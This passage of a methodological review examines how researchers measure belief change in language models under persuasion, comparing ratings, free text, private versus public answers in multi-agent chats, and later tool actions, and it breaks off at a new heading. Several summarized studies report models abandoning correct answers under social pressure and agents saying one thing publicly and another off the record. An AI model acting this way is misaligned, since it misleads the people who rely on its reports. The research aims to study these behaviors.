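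The implicit check changes the answer format but leaves the persuasion in the model's context. It shows that the persuasion affects one-word answers as well as prose. It can't show that the model accepts the claim, because a model that yields to its partner in prose may also yield in one word. The paper's first version was titled *Vulnerability of LLMs' Belief Systems?*, and the later wording, "Stated Beliefs", describes the measurement better.

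Changing the format makes a difference. Huang and colleagues print six conversations in which GPT-4o-mini abandons a correct answer. In one, the false claim is that cholesterol and other lipids, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking carry the same risk of heart attack for women as for men. After an emotional appeal on the second turn, GPT-4o-mini's written reply changed to "Yes", but its answer to the check didn't change until the third turn. One would expect this delay if the model was partly accommodating its partner.

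In another conversation, the false claim was that the film *The Terminal* was not based on a true story. GPT-4o-mini's first reply began with "No" and then described the real refugee who inspired the film. The check kept recording the correct answer until the fourth turn. The "No" could mean that the film was not based on a true story, or that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with its partner, who had just said it wasn't. The rest of the reply suggests disagreement, but a program that read only the first word would have recorded that GPT-4o-mini was persuaded immediately. In all six conversations, the word for the wrong answer appears in a written reply before the check records a change, though in three of them the first "No" is ambiguous in this way. The examples can't show how often the formats give different answers, because the researchers chose them for illustration and give no overall count.

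Asking for a confidence score with each answer can also change how persuadable a model looks. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a score from 0 to 5. On the hate-speech questions, Qwen 2.5-7B kept 61.1 percent of its correct answers without the score and 4.9 percent with it. On the factual questions, the share that Mistral 7B kept rose from 8.9 to 45.2 percent. Resistance, averaged over the persuasion strategies, fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. A study that used only one of these formats could have ranked either model as more persuadable, depending on the format.

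### Permission to stay neutral

Most rating scales have a midpoint, which a forced choice lacks. If a model rates a claim Neutral and then has to pick a side, its pick neither clearly matches nor clearly contradicts the rating. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the apparent match between models' stated preferences and their choices.

They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, they asked each model to compare pairs of values in the abstract, and ranked the values by how often each won. For revealed preferences, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favors some values over others, and ranked the values with Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from wins and losses. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, a correlation calculated from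 ranks.

In the forced-choice version, the model had to pick one of the two options. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The researchers dropped these neutral answers before ranking the values.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; ρ about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
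| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher across models; ρ about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore look inconsistent, fairly consistent or unrankable, depending on whether it may decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise in the middle row to the removal of weak preferences. A model with no real preference between two values still picks one when forced to choose, perhaps based on the wording, and these arbitrary picks distort its ranking. When it can say "Depends", only its firmer preferences remain, and they predict its choices better.

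This explanation is plausible, but the higher correlation covers only the comparisons in which a model chose a side. When neutral answers were available, models gave them in at least 48.2 percent of the abstract comparisons, and some gave them every time. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If researchers ask about each pair once and the model is neutral on half, 60 comparisons remain. If it is neutral on 90 percent, only 12 remain, which is too few to link 16 values into a single order. The drop in the bottom row is partly due to this shortage of comparisons. Variants of Mistral-3-8B chose a neutral answer in nearly all the dilemmas, so a correlation near zero there reflects missing choices more than choices that contradict the stated values.

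The apparent link between capability and consistency also depends on the format. Among the 16 models with scores on a general capability index, the match between rankings rose with capability in the middle condition (ρ = 0.58, *p* = 0.02) but not in the other two (ρ = −0.2 and −0.04). With so few models and three conditions tested, the one positive result is weak evidence that more capable models are more consistent.

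Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it responded to the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, including for every Claude model. Seeing its earlier statements may help a model repeat them on a restated scale, but it doesn't reliably make the model's choices in unfamiliar situations match those statements.

*Mind the Gap* involves no persuasion, so it measures models' stances but not changes in them. Its main lesson for a before-and-after study is to count neutral answers instead of deleting them. An argument may change a model's view from a firm position to "Depends", or from "Depends" to a position. A forced choice would record the first as either no change or a full reversal, and deleting neutral answers would remove both from the data. A table comparing the stance before the argument with the stance after it, with neutral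 as its own category, shows both. Making the same table for the other format shows whether the two formats recorded the same kind of change.

### Ratings and free text

Early work on models' values relied heavily on survey questions, according to Mahajan and colleagues, and researchers who studied political leanings also borrowed their methods from the social sciences. Later work cast doubt on the practice. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, cite a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues in which trivial changes of format shifted models' answers by more than the differences between cultures that such surveys are meant to measure.

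Samway and colleagues directly compared ratings with written answers. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster or civil unrest, and translated them into seven more languages. Models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The models also wrote a paragraph about each restriction, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. The researchers compared the full distributions of scores because two formats can have the same average even if one gives mostly 3s and the other a mix of 1s and 5s.

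The two formats agreed closely for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B but poorly for Llama 3.3 70B in every language. Llama 3.3 70B was also the model whose ratings of false claims fitted its multiple-choice answers worst in the study by Bozdag and colleagues. Four people judged 20 of the scenarios for comparison. No model differed significantly from them on the numerical scale, but nine of eleven did in their written answers, mostly by endorsing restrictions more often. With only 20 scenarios, the comparison could have missed real differences on the scale, but the result is still a reason not to check models with ratings alone.

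Some of the disagreement between formats comes from scoring the text. When two people scored 100 of the paragraphs, they gave the same score to 56 percent and were within one point on 95 percent, with a kappa of 0.43. Because readers disagree by a point this often, a one-point gap between a rating and a single written answer is not a sign of inconsistency. Only gaps that persist over many answers, or that cross from one side of the scale to the other, should be treated as inconsistency.

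*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political stance, uses a more careful procedure. Models answer multiple-choice items and also write up to 50 words on an issue, in response to prompts that don't directly ask for their own opinion. Three other models score each text without knowing which model wrote it or under what condition, and the researchers use the median score. Human annotators check a subset. When a model refuses or gives no usable rating, the researchers ask up to five more times, and they exclude the prompt only if all six attempts fail. This retry rule needs care in persuasion research because a model that declines five times and then answers once enters the main analysis with a stance, although it usually took none. The researchers report first-attempt refusal rates separately, so readers can see how often this could have happened.

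Neither study tests whether written answers change when ratings do. To test that, researchers could have the persuadee write a short piece of advice on the issue before and after the exchange, without asking it to state a position. Judges would score the texts without seeing the ratings or knowing which text came first. If ratings rise by 1.5 points on average and the advice scores rise by 1.2, the two formats show a similar change. If the advice scores rise by only 0.1, the persuader mostly changed the rating and had little effect on the advice. The neutral conversations used as a control for the ratings should also be used for the advice.

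## Comparing what a model says in a group with its private answer

A model that accommodates its partner on a rating scale may do the same on a multiple-choice question, since the partner is still present. As another check, researchers ask the model for a private answer in a separate call that the other participants cannot see, and compare it with what the model says in front of them.

### Collecting a private answer

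At a chosen point in a discussion, researchers send the model what it has seen so far and ask their question, usually adding that nobody else will see the reply. They leave the reply out of the discussion, as in the implicit belief check. Most studies do this with groups of agents, each a copy of a language model with its own name and instructions.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities. Each agent answered a survey question about international relations alone, debated it in a group of five, and then answered it alone again. Of the agents who began as the only dissenter, 46 percent changed their private answer, usually to the group's. The other 54 percent gave their first answer again, though many of them had said something different in the debate. Their public answers alone wouldn't have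 shown which agents had changed their private answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked models a question after six peers had all given the same wrong answer, but didn't ask again in private. GPT-4o missed 24 percent of the questions it had earlier answered correctly alone, and the test can't show how many of those wrong answers it would have repeated in private.

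How the private answer is collected affects the result. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents give their private answer either in the same reply as their public one or in a separate call. Agents went along with the majority in public at fairly similar rates under both methods. But with a separate call, more of the agents that went along had also adopted the majority's answer in private, so their public agreement looked more like acceptance.

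Mansuri and colleagues prefer the separate call because a model tends to keep two answers in one reply consistent. That tendency would make the answers match more often in a joint reply, but they matched less often. Differences between the prompts may explain why. In the main task, the joint prompt reminded the agent of its previous recommendation and the separate one did not. Asking for a "private" and a "public" line side by side may also lead the model to assume that the two should differ.

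A private answer can also change without social influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked agents to reconsider exam questions on which their group had disagreed, without showing them anyone else's answer. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agents changed 37 percent of their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents 12 percent, and Qwen3-Plus agents 74 percent. Private answers therefore need the same no-discussion control as ratings do.

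An agent may agree in public to avoid friction while keeping its own view in private. It may also adopt a view privately without voicing it, because the view is unpopular or because an open discussion doesn't require anyone to state an answer. Social psychologists have long linked the first pattern to pressure from majorities and the second to influence from minorities. In an experiment by Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), a confederate called blue slides green. When participants thought the confederate held a minority view, the afterimage colors they reported shifted, and the shift was larger after the confederate left.

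### False answers that agents gave mostly in private

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, put ten agents running on the same model in a chatroom to discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. Each agent spoke once per round, in random order, and could see the last five rounds. Depending on the run, zero, one or three agents were attackers, who were told to assert a particular false answer confidently but not to invent sources. The other agents had ordinary personas, such as a teacher or a librarian, and were not warned about attackers.

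The researchers ran this experiment with six models and 143 questions from the question sets CounterFact, PopQA and SimpleQA. In one example, the attackers said Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, which is by John Wyndham. After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question privately in a separate call. A judge model labeled this private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and labeled each public message by its stance toward the false claim.

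Without attackers, only 0.6 percent of ordinary agents ended with the false answer, so repeated asking did not produce that answer. The figure rose to 44.8 percent with one attacker and 60.5 percent with three. In the three-attacker condition, once at least one attacker had spoken, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of turns and endorsed it publicly in 19.7 percent.

Crossing the two answers gives the following categories:

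| Private answer | Public message | Category | Share of turns with that private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Endorses the false claim | Full infection | 34.3% |
| False | Hedges or ignores it | Hidden infection | 57.8% |
| False | Rejects it | Inconsistent | 7.4% |
| True | Rejects it | Robust correction | 61.9% |
| True | Hedges | Social accommodation | About 36%, together with silent knowers |
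| True | Ignores it | Silent knower | See above |
| True | Endorses it | Performative endorsement | 2.3% |

Agents rarely complied in the usual sense of endorsing the claim while privately rejecting it. Hidden infection, in which an agent privately accepts the claim without endorsing it in the chat, was much more common. In one conversation, the attackers said that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies instead of Amsterdam. An agent, Grace, privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round. In the chat, Grace only remarked on how many people had come across Amsterdam and asked what might explain the discrepancy. Someone rating agreement from the public messages alone would have missed about two thirds of the turns in which the agent privately gave the false answer.

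The timing of the private question explains little of this. 87.7 percent of the false private answers were already false before the round began, so most did not come from agents that spoke first and changed their answer later in the round. When no other message came between the public turn and the private answer, agents with a false answer still hedged on or ignored the claim 54 to 56 percent of the time.

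A more serious problem is that the two answers differ in format as well as audience. The private answer must be one sentence, while an agent can say anything in the chat. Also, nothing in the printed private prompt indicates that the reply is private. The agent's instructions still describe it as a member of a group chat, and it is asked to use its knowledge and what was discussed. Much of the gap may therefore come from asking the agent directly rather than from its being unobserved.

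Huang, Zou and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer still rejected the claim in 61.9 percent of their chat turns, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3 percent. This shows that the chat left room for clear positions, but agents have more reason to speak up when they disagree than when they agree. A better control would ask agents the same direct question in public. The chat format can also lead agents to express more agreement in their words than in their numerical positions. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents adopted a biased minority's rhetoric more than they moved toward its numerical position.

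### Asking for the agent's own view

Because the private question mentioned the discussion, agents might have been reporting the group's answer instead of their own. Huang, Zou and colleagues checked this by rebuilding saved conversations and asking the agents again in different words. In one version, they asked for the answer "you yourself believe is correct" and added that the agent could disagree with the discussion. In another, they asked only which answer the group had mainly converged on.

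| Question | Agents giving the false answer at the end, three attackers |
|---|---|
| Original private question | 58.8% |
| The agent's own view | 53.1% |
| Own view, with the agent's earlier messages made anonymous | 53.9% |
| The group's conclusion | 61.5% |

Of the agents who first gave the false answer, 86.4 percent gave it again as their own view, and 9.1 percent returned to the truth. Making the agents' earlier messages anonymous barely changed the results, so they were not just staying consistent with messages they recognized as their own. Some agents did distinguish the group's answer from their own, since 13.7 percent of those who said the group had settled on the false answer gave the true answer as their own.

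The check makes it unlikely that most agents were merely summarizing. But the averages cover large differences between models. An added instruction asking for the agent's own view lowered the share of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 4, which removed about a fifth of that model's apparent conversions. The share fell from 67.4 to 57.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and barely changed for Mistral Small 3.2.

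The researchers also paired one attacker with one ordinary agent, which is close to the usual setup of one persuader and one persuadee. On the same questions, 45.6 percent of the ordinary agents in these pairs ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3 percent in groups of ten with one attacker. The difference was not statistically significant, so the change in private answers doesn't seem to require a larger group.

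That weakens the comparison with minority influence, which Huang, Zou and colleagues use to explain the gap. The human evidence also fits imperfectly, because asking an agent outright for the disputed fact is a direct measure. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, summarize a review in which majorities were more influential than minorities on direct measures, both in public and in private. Minorities matched majorities only on indirect private measures, where people hardly noticed that their answers might align them with the minority.

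### Public agreement without private change

In other studies, agents agree more in public than in private. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a choice with no correct answer for an agent to learn from its peers. The prompt placed a model in a meeting of 20 people who had to choose whether to display a banana or an apple. In one example, it told the model that its "current private preference" was the apple and that the people the model had asked preferred the banana. The model then voted, either by a named ballot visible to the group or by secret ballot. The rest of the prompt was the same, so any difference between the votes came from the stated audience.

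When there were four peers, four of the six models voted with them more often on a named ballot than on an unnamed one. GPT-5.1 did not respond to the named ballot alone, but it conformed when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review, or that the same people would go on working together. Llama-3.1-8B hardly conformed under any condition. For the four models that responded to the named ballot, some of the agreement depended on being identified, which named votes alone would not have shown.

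This is good evidence that telling a model who will see its answer can change the answer, but weaker evidence that the models kept a private view. The prompt gave the models their preference, so a secret vote for the apple may only show that they followed the prompt. A secret vote for the banana doesn't show a change of taste either, since someone who prefers apples might reasonably let colleagues have the fruit they want. The researchers ran each condition 120 times per model, but mostly at or near temperature zero, where a model's output varies little, so the repetitions provide less evidence than 120 separate voters would.

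*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others accept it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a full return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them a private belief against the policy and 4 a belief in favor. Before the discussion, each agent stated its view in response to a prompt that promised secrecy. Across eight models, the agents that privately opposed the policy then conformed in public at average rates of 64 to 94 percent.

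Someone who read only the public statements would have thought the groups broadly accepted policies that 80 percent of their members had instructions to oppose. Agents who had read the discussion also underestimated the opposition. When YS privately asked dissenting agents how many members opposed the policy, GPT-4o agents estimated 49 percent on average and Kimi-K2.7 agents estimated 42 percent.

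But YS did not ask the dissenting agents for their private views again after the discussion. An agent that the others had persuaded would still count as a private dissenter, so YS can't show that agents agreed publicly without changing their minds. The standard prompt also gave dissenters the goal of fitting in. Conformity was still 52 to 92 percent without that goal and the description of the apparent consensus, which YS takes as evidence that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from instructions. However, the remaining prompt still labeled the agent's view a "private belief" and described who endorsed the policy, in scenarios written to make dissent socially risky. Either could encourage an agent to keep its objections to itself.

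*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this timing problem by having agents answer both publicly and off the record at every turn, from the same conversation history and in the same format. Each answer gave one of two decisions, followed by an explanation. In ordinary conditions, the public and off-the-record decisions of the agent under study differed in 2.8 percent of turns. When its role made visible disagreement risky, for instance because it depended on the other party's sponsorship, they differed in 39.9 percent. The agents also filled in Likert-scale surveys in both channels. Under pressure, they rated the proposal more skeptically off the record, so an audience can affect agreement ratings too.

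### Why the results point in opposite directions

The studies differ in where an agent's first view comes from, what disagreement costs it, and which public messages count as agreement.

| Study | Source of the first view | Pressure to agree | Public response that counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zou and colleagues | The model's own knowledge | Repeated assertions, with no stated cost of disagreeing | A clear endorsement |
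| Bito and colleagues | A preference stated in the prompt | A named ballot, sometimes with a performance review | A vote for the peers' option |
| YS | A belief stated in the prompt | An endorsed policy and a goal of fitting in | Anything except opposition |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | A role with its own priorities | Dependence on the other party | A choice of the other party's option |

An assigned view stays in the prompt throughout the discussion, so an agent can repeat it whenever someone asks for its private belief. In *Believed but Not Said*, nothing in the prompt reminded the model of the true answer. The model had to produce it from its weights, despite a context full of confident assertions. Private answers are therefore easier to change in that study than in the others, which assigned views.

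The subject of the discussion also matters. If ten people discuss who wrote a novel, their statements are evidence, and an agent may adopt their answer without wanting to please them. The fruit vote offers no such evidence, except in a separate condition where the peers had seen the room. In the workplace scenarios, an agent has reasons to hide its view but may have little reason to change it.

How researchers score noncommittal messages may matter most. YS counts a message that neither supports nor opposes the claim as conformity, while Huang, Zou and colleagues don't count it as endorsement. Applying YS's rule to the chatroom data would reverse the gap, so the same conversations can show hidden conversion under one rule and public compliance under the other. Agents rejected the false claim in 7.4 percent of turns when their private answer was false and in 61.9 percent when it was true.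 If every turn without a false private answer is treated as having a true one, agents failed to reject the claim in roughly two thirds of exposed turns, which is more than the 51.6 percent in which their private answer was false.

The results also vary by model. Under pressure from a future relationship, the two decisions in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' study differed in 91 percent of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro but in 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In an experiment by Mansuri and colleagues, public and private answers already matched in three of the four models, while GPT-4o-mini showed a clear gap.

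### Whether a private answer is closer to a belief

A private answer removes one reason for a model to misreport its view, but the model still produces that answer from the same persona, conversation and question. The statement that nobody will see its reply also becomes part of its context. In one of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' scenarios, an agent said off the record that it had publicly supported a promotion to honor its sponsor's influence, although the evidence was insufficient. That explanation could be the view behind its public answer, or a plausible portrayal of how an employee speaks in confidence. The researchers say that the private channel is not "a privileged readout of belief".

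What an agent says in public may also shape its later private answer. In the chatroom study, Huang, Zou and colleagues looked at agents who held the true answer and spoke first in a round. Of those who publicly endorsed the false claim, 27.8 percent gave the false answer privately after the round, compared with 1.8 percent of those who rejected it. The agents who endorsed it may already have been closer to switching, so this doesn't prove that endorsing the claim changed their private answers. Still, the private answer is not necessarily an earlier, unchanged view that the public one conceals.

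Private answers are still a useful test of acceptance. A model fails if it agrees with the group publicly but disagrees privately. If it agrees in both settings, it passes this test but might still fail others. For example, *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that agents that yield to the majority still represent their original premise in their internal activations.

For a persuasion study, the cleanest comparison uses the same question for the public and private ratings and changes only the sentence about who will see the answer. Researchers should collect the two ratings in separate copies of the conversation, before and after the arguments, and do the same with a neutral conversation. Suppose the public rating rises by 2 points after the arguments and the private one by 1, while neither changes after the neutral conversation. Then half of the change in the public rating depends on the audience,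 and the other half remains when the model is told that nobody will see its answer.

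## Measuring what the model does afterwards

Asking a model in private removes the audience, but the model is still answering the disputed question. It could endorse a claim in every format, public or private, and keep making the same choices as before. To check, researchers need to measure its behavior before and after the exchange, on the same issues as the rating. Geng and colleagues took these measurements for six models.

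### Stances, ratings and actions

In two of the four activities, another model argues against the model's position. In a debate, each side tries to persuade the other by any means it likes. In the persuasion task, only one side tries to persuade the other, over ten rounds, using an assigned technique: information, values, norms, empathy or elite cues (endorsements from respected figures). The items were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are borderline requests that one model accepts and the other refuses. With three runs per item, each condition had 180 conversations.

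The other two activities have no persuader. The model either reads up to 80,000 words of a political text, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or Karl Marx's *Capital*, or researches the text on the web. Seven of the texts lean conservative and seven lean progressive. The questions cover 51 political topics, including gun control and the death penalty.

The researchers record an action in addition to the rating from 0 to 100 and the choice between two opposing statements (the binary stance). One dilemma concerns a street performance whose organizers lack permits for amplified sound and projections. The stance question is whether the city should let it go ahead. To get the action, the researchers tell the model that it is a city official and ask whether it would allow the performance with monitoring, make the artists scale it down, or halt it. GPT-5-mini then assigns the reply to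 the supporting or the opposing statement. In the printed example, the model approves the performance with a sound limit, a crowd cap and an early finish, and GPT-5-mini counts this as support.

This is a hypothetical decision in free text, so it is closer to a written answer than to an action. The measure also can't detect a change from unconditional approval to approval with heavy restrictions.

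For the political topics, the model works with simulated tools. In the immigration task, it staffs a border checkpoint, where it can list applicants, inspect an application, and approve or deny entry. In the printed example, the applicant is a French citizen traveling on business whose record shows no documents. The model denied entry, and the judge model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an official who opposed stricter controls might also turn away a traveler without documents. And the task records no shift if a model denies entry both before and after reading, however much its view of immigration has changed.

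The table gives the percentage of stances that shifted, followed by the percentage of actions. The persuasion column is for the information technique.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
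| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that the changes in behavior "align with stated belief shifts", but in their results section they call the two misaligned and, a few lines later, partially misaligned. The table has evidence for both descriptions. Persuasion shifted many of GPT-5's stances and many of its actions. But after a debate, GPT-5 changed more than twice as many stances as Claude 4 Sonnet did, while the two models changed their actions about equally often.

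### What the totals leave open

The percentages show how many stances and actions shifted, but not whether they shifted on the same items. Suppose that every stance question has a matching action, as the street performance does. GPT-5's figures after persuasion (72.7 and 43.3 percent) are then compatible with very different results:

| Share of items on which | Least possible overlap | No relation | Greatest possible overlap |
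|---|---|---|---|
| Stance and action both shifted | 16.0% | 31.5% | 43.3% |
| Only the stance shifted | 56.7% | 41.2% | 29.4% |
| Only the action shifted | 27.3% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Neither shifted | 0% | 15.5% | 27.3% |

If GPT-5's stance shifts and action changes overlapped as much as possible, it changed its action on 60 percent of the items where its stance shifted and on none of the others. A change of stance would then be a useful sign of a change in behavior. If they overlapped as little as possible, it changed its action on only 22 percent of the items where its stance shifted and on every item where its stance held. For Claude 4 Sonnet after a debate, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 24.9 percent of items, so its action might have changed every time its stance shifted, or on none of those items.

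A large overlap would still not prove that the two measures agree. A model might say it favors the performance but halt it when acting as an official, then reverse both after the debate. It would count as having shifted on both measures, even though its stance and action conflicted both before and after the debate. Researchers therefore need to publish which side the stance and the action were on for each item, before and after the debate.

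The study has no control that asks the questions twice with no activity in between, so it is also unclear how many of the shifts would have happened anyway. The rate of change after the research activity gives a rough upper limit on this random variation. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its stances after research, so random variation in its stances on these topics is probably small. But it changed 9.9 percent of its actions, and much of that could be noise. It changed 10.1 percent of its actions after reading, so reading may have had no effect on them. Reading may also have had no effect on the actions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed 25.6 percent of the time after reading and 23.6 percent after research. The debates and persuasion tasks used different items and a different measure of behavior, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

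### Whether larger rating changes go with more changed actions

The published averages allow a cruder test. If ratings track behavior, the conditions that move a model's rating furthest should also change the most actions. The debate and the five persuasion techniques give six conditions for each of the four models tested with a persuader. The correlations below use the average rating movement and the percentage of shifted actions in each condition.

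| Model | Average rating movement (points) | Actions shifted | Correlation across six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.0 to 35.6 | 40.0% to 43.9% | −0.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 13.5 to 19.6 | 36.7% to 43.9% | −0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.6 to 13.4 | 17.8% to 26.7% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.7 to 25.4 | 20.0% to 27.2% | −0.08 |

None of these correlations suggests that ratings track actions, but six points are too few to rule it out. At that sample size, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. All four results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

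The share of actions changed also varied too little between techniques for anything to predict it. For GPT-5, it ranged from 40.0 to 43.9 percent, or 72 to 79 conversations out of 180, a difference chance could easily produce. In their analysis of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, Geng and colleagues found that the choice of technique affected stances and ratings but had no detectable effect on actions (*p* = 0.98). Appeals to values moved GPT-5's rating by 8.6 points more than appeals to empathy did, but the two changed almost the same share of its actions (40.0 and 41.7 percent), so the ratings would not have helped a researcher choose the best technique for changing its actions.

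The reading experiment gives a very different picture. Its appendix lists results for each of the 14 texts, which allows the same calculation with more points:

| Model | Correlation across all 14 texts | Correlation across the 7 conservative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.21 | −0.19 |

With 14 data points, a correlation above about 0.53 is significant, so for three of the four models the texts that moved ratings further also changed more actions. The two experiments' results differ mostly because the texts varied widely in their effects, while the persuasion techniques all had similar effects, which left little variation to correlate. The texts moved Grok 4's average rating by between −1 and 56 points and changed between 10 and 70 percent of its actions.

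These figures need some caution because they are still totals for each text and can't show whether the rating and the action changed on the same topics. The tool tasks also covered only 39 of the 51 topics. And the figures for individual texts imply that Grok 4 changed 32.5 percent of its actions on average, while the main results give 23.3 percent.

The correlations also don't show that arguments moved the ratings. Geng and colleagues repeated part of the reading experiment after masking the sentences most relevant to each topic. Grok 4 shifted its stance in 90 percent of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83 to 90 percent with the 10 to 200 most relevant sentences masked. If Grok 4 didn't need the relevant passages, it may have taken on the general outlook of the texts, which would change its ratings and its tool choices together. The ratings would then predict its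 behavior well, but they would reflect a role it had adopted rather than arguments it had accepted.

### Actions that keep shifting

Geng and colleagues also measured how the shifts developed over two to ten rounds, for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet with the information and empathy techniques. Stances changed early and then settled, but actions kept shifting as the conversation got longer. The researchers suggest that longer conversations give models more opportunity to adapt their actions.

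A single view could determine both the stance and the decision even if they shift at different times, because a decision may require more conviction. A model could endorse the street performance as soon as it leans slightly in favor, but approve it in the role of an official only once it is fairly sure. A binary stance can't show whether conviction keeps growing after the stance switches, but the rating from 0 to 100 could, so plotting it by round would help test this explanation. If the rating stopped moving when the stance did, something other than the stated view must have driven the later changes in action, perhaps a general tendency to go along with the partner that grows with the conversation.

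The result can depend on when behavior is measured. Researchers who check a model's actions after two rounds may conclude that persuasion changed only what the model said, even if its actions would also have changed after ten.

### Tasks unrelated to the argument

In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether persuading a model on one subject also affects its work on another. They used three small models as agents (GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B) and gave them style instructions such as "lively, curious, and results-oriented".

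The agent first chooses between two opposing claims, such as that social media platforms should or should not be liable for users' harmful posts. It then reads one persuasive sentence for the other side, says whether it agrees, restates the position in its own words, and names a consideration it would apply in future. The researchers ask for its stance again, and then it either writes code or researches an unrelated topic on the web. In one control condition, a neutral text of the same length replaces the persuasive sentence. In another, the agent gets no added text.

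The table shows web research by GPT-4.1-nano. Its last two rows come from a separate test that wrote a position directly into the prompt.

| What came before the task | Duration (seconds) | Searches | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 83.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Neutral text | 61.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Persuasive text, all runs | 95.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Persuasive text, stance changed | 94.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
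| Persuasive text, stance unchanged | 97.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Prompt states that the agent is neutral | 102.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Prompt states that the agent believes the claim | not given | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Runs with persuasive text took 56 percent longer than runs with neutral text, but only 15 percent longer than runs with no added text. The difference between the persuasive and neutral runs was 34 seconds, 22 of which arose because the agent finished sooner with neutral text than with no added text. Jeong and colleagues prefer the neutral comparison because it matches the length of the earlier conversation. That is a sound reason, but the neutral text changes the agent's behavior too much to be the only baseline. Testing several different neutral texts would show how much durations vary with any added text.

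The rows for changed and unchanged stances are the most relevant to agreement ratings. If the change of stance had caused the extra activity, agents that kept their stance should have behaved more like the controls, but they behaved almost identically to agents that changed theirs. Combinations of style instruction and persuasion tactic that changed more stances also did not reliably have larger effects on the task.

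Smaller checks gave inconsistent results. In one, which used only evidence-based persuasion, agents that changed their stance ran more searches than those that didn't (5.3 compared with 3.3). In another, about whether someone may cut in line at a deli, they ran fewer (5.3 compared with 7.2). Agents also weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so those that changed their stance may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

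### Stances that change without persuasion

The two groups may have looked alike partly because the change of stance had little to do with persuasion. In a separate test of opinions, Jeong and colleagues recorded how often agents changed their stance when no persuasion tactic was used.

| Model | Changed stance with no tactic | Changed stance with a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 80% | 85% to 91% |
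| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 38% | 46% to 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 66% to 81% |

A model that picked a side at random would switch only half the time, so random answers can't explain the figures for GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-8B. Something in the procedure must be making them switch. Repeating the question could be enough, since models may respond as if the repetition meant their first answer was wrong. The tactics raised GPT-4.1-nano's switching rate by at most 11 percentage points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's.

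Most of the agents that Jeong and colleagues counted as persuaded would therefore probably have changed their stance anyway.

### Writing the belief into the prompt

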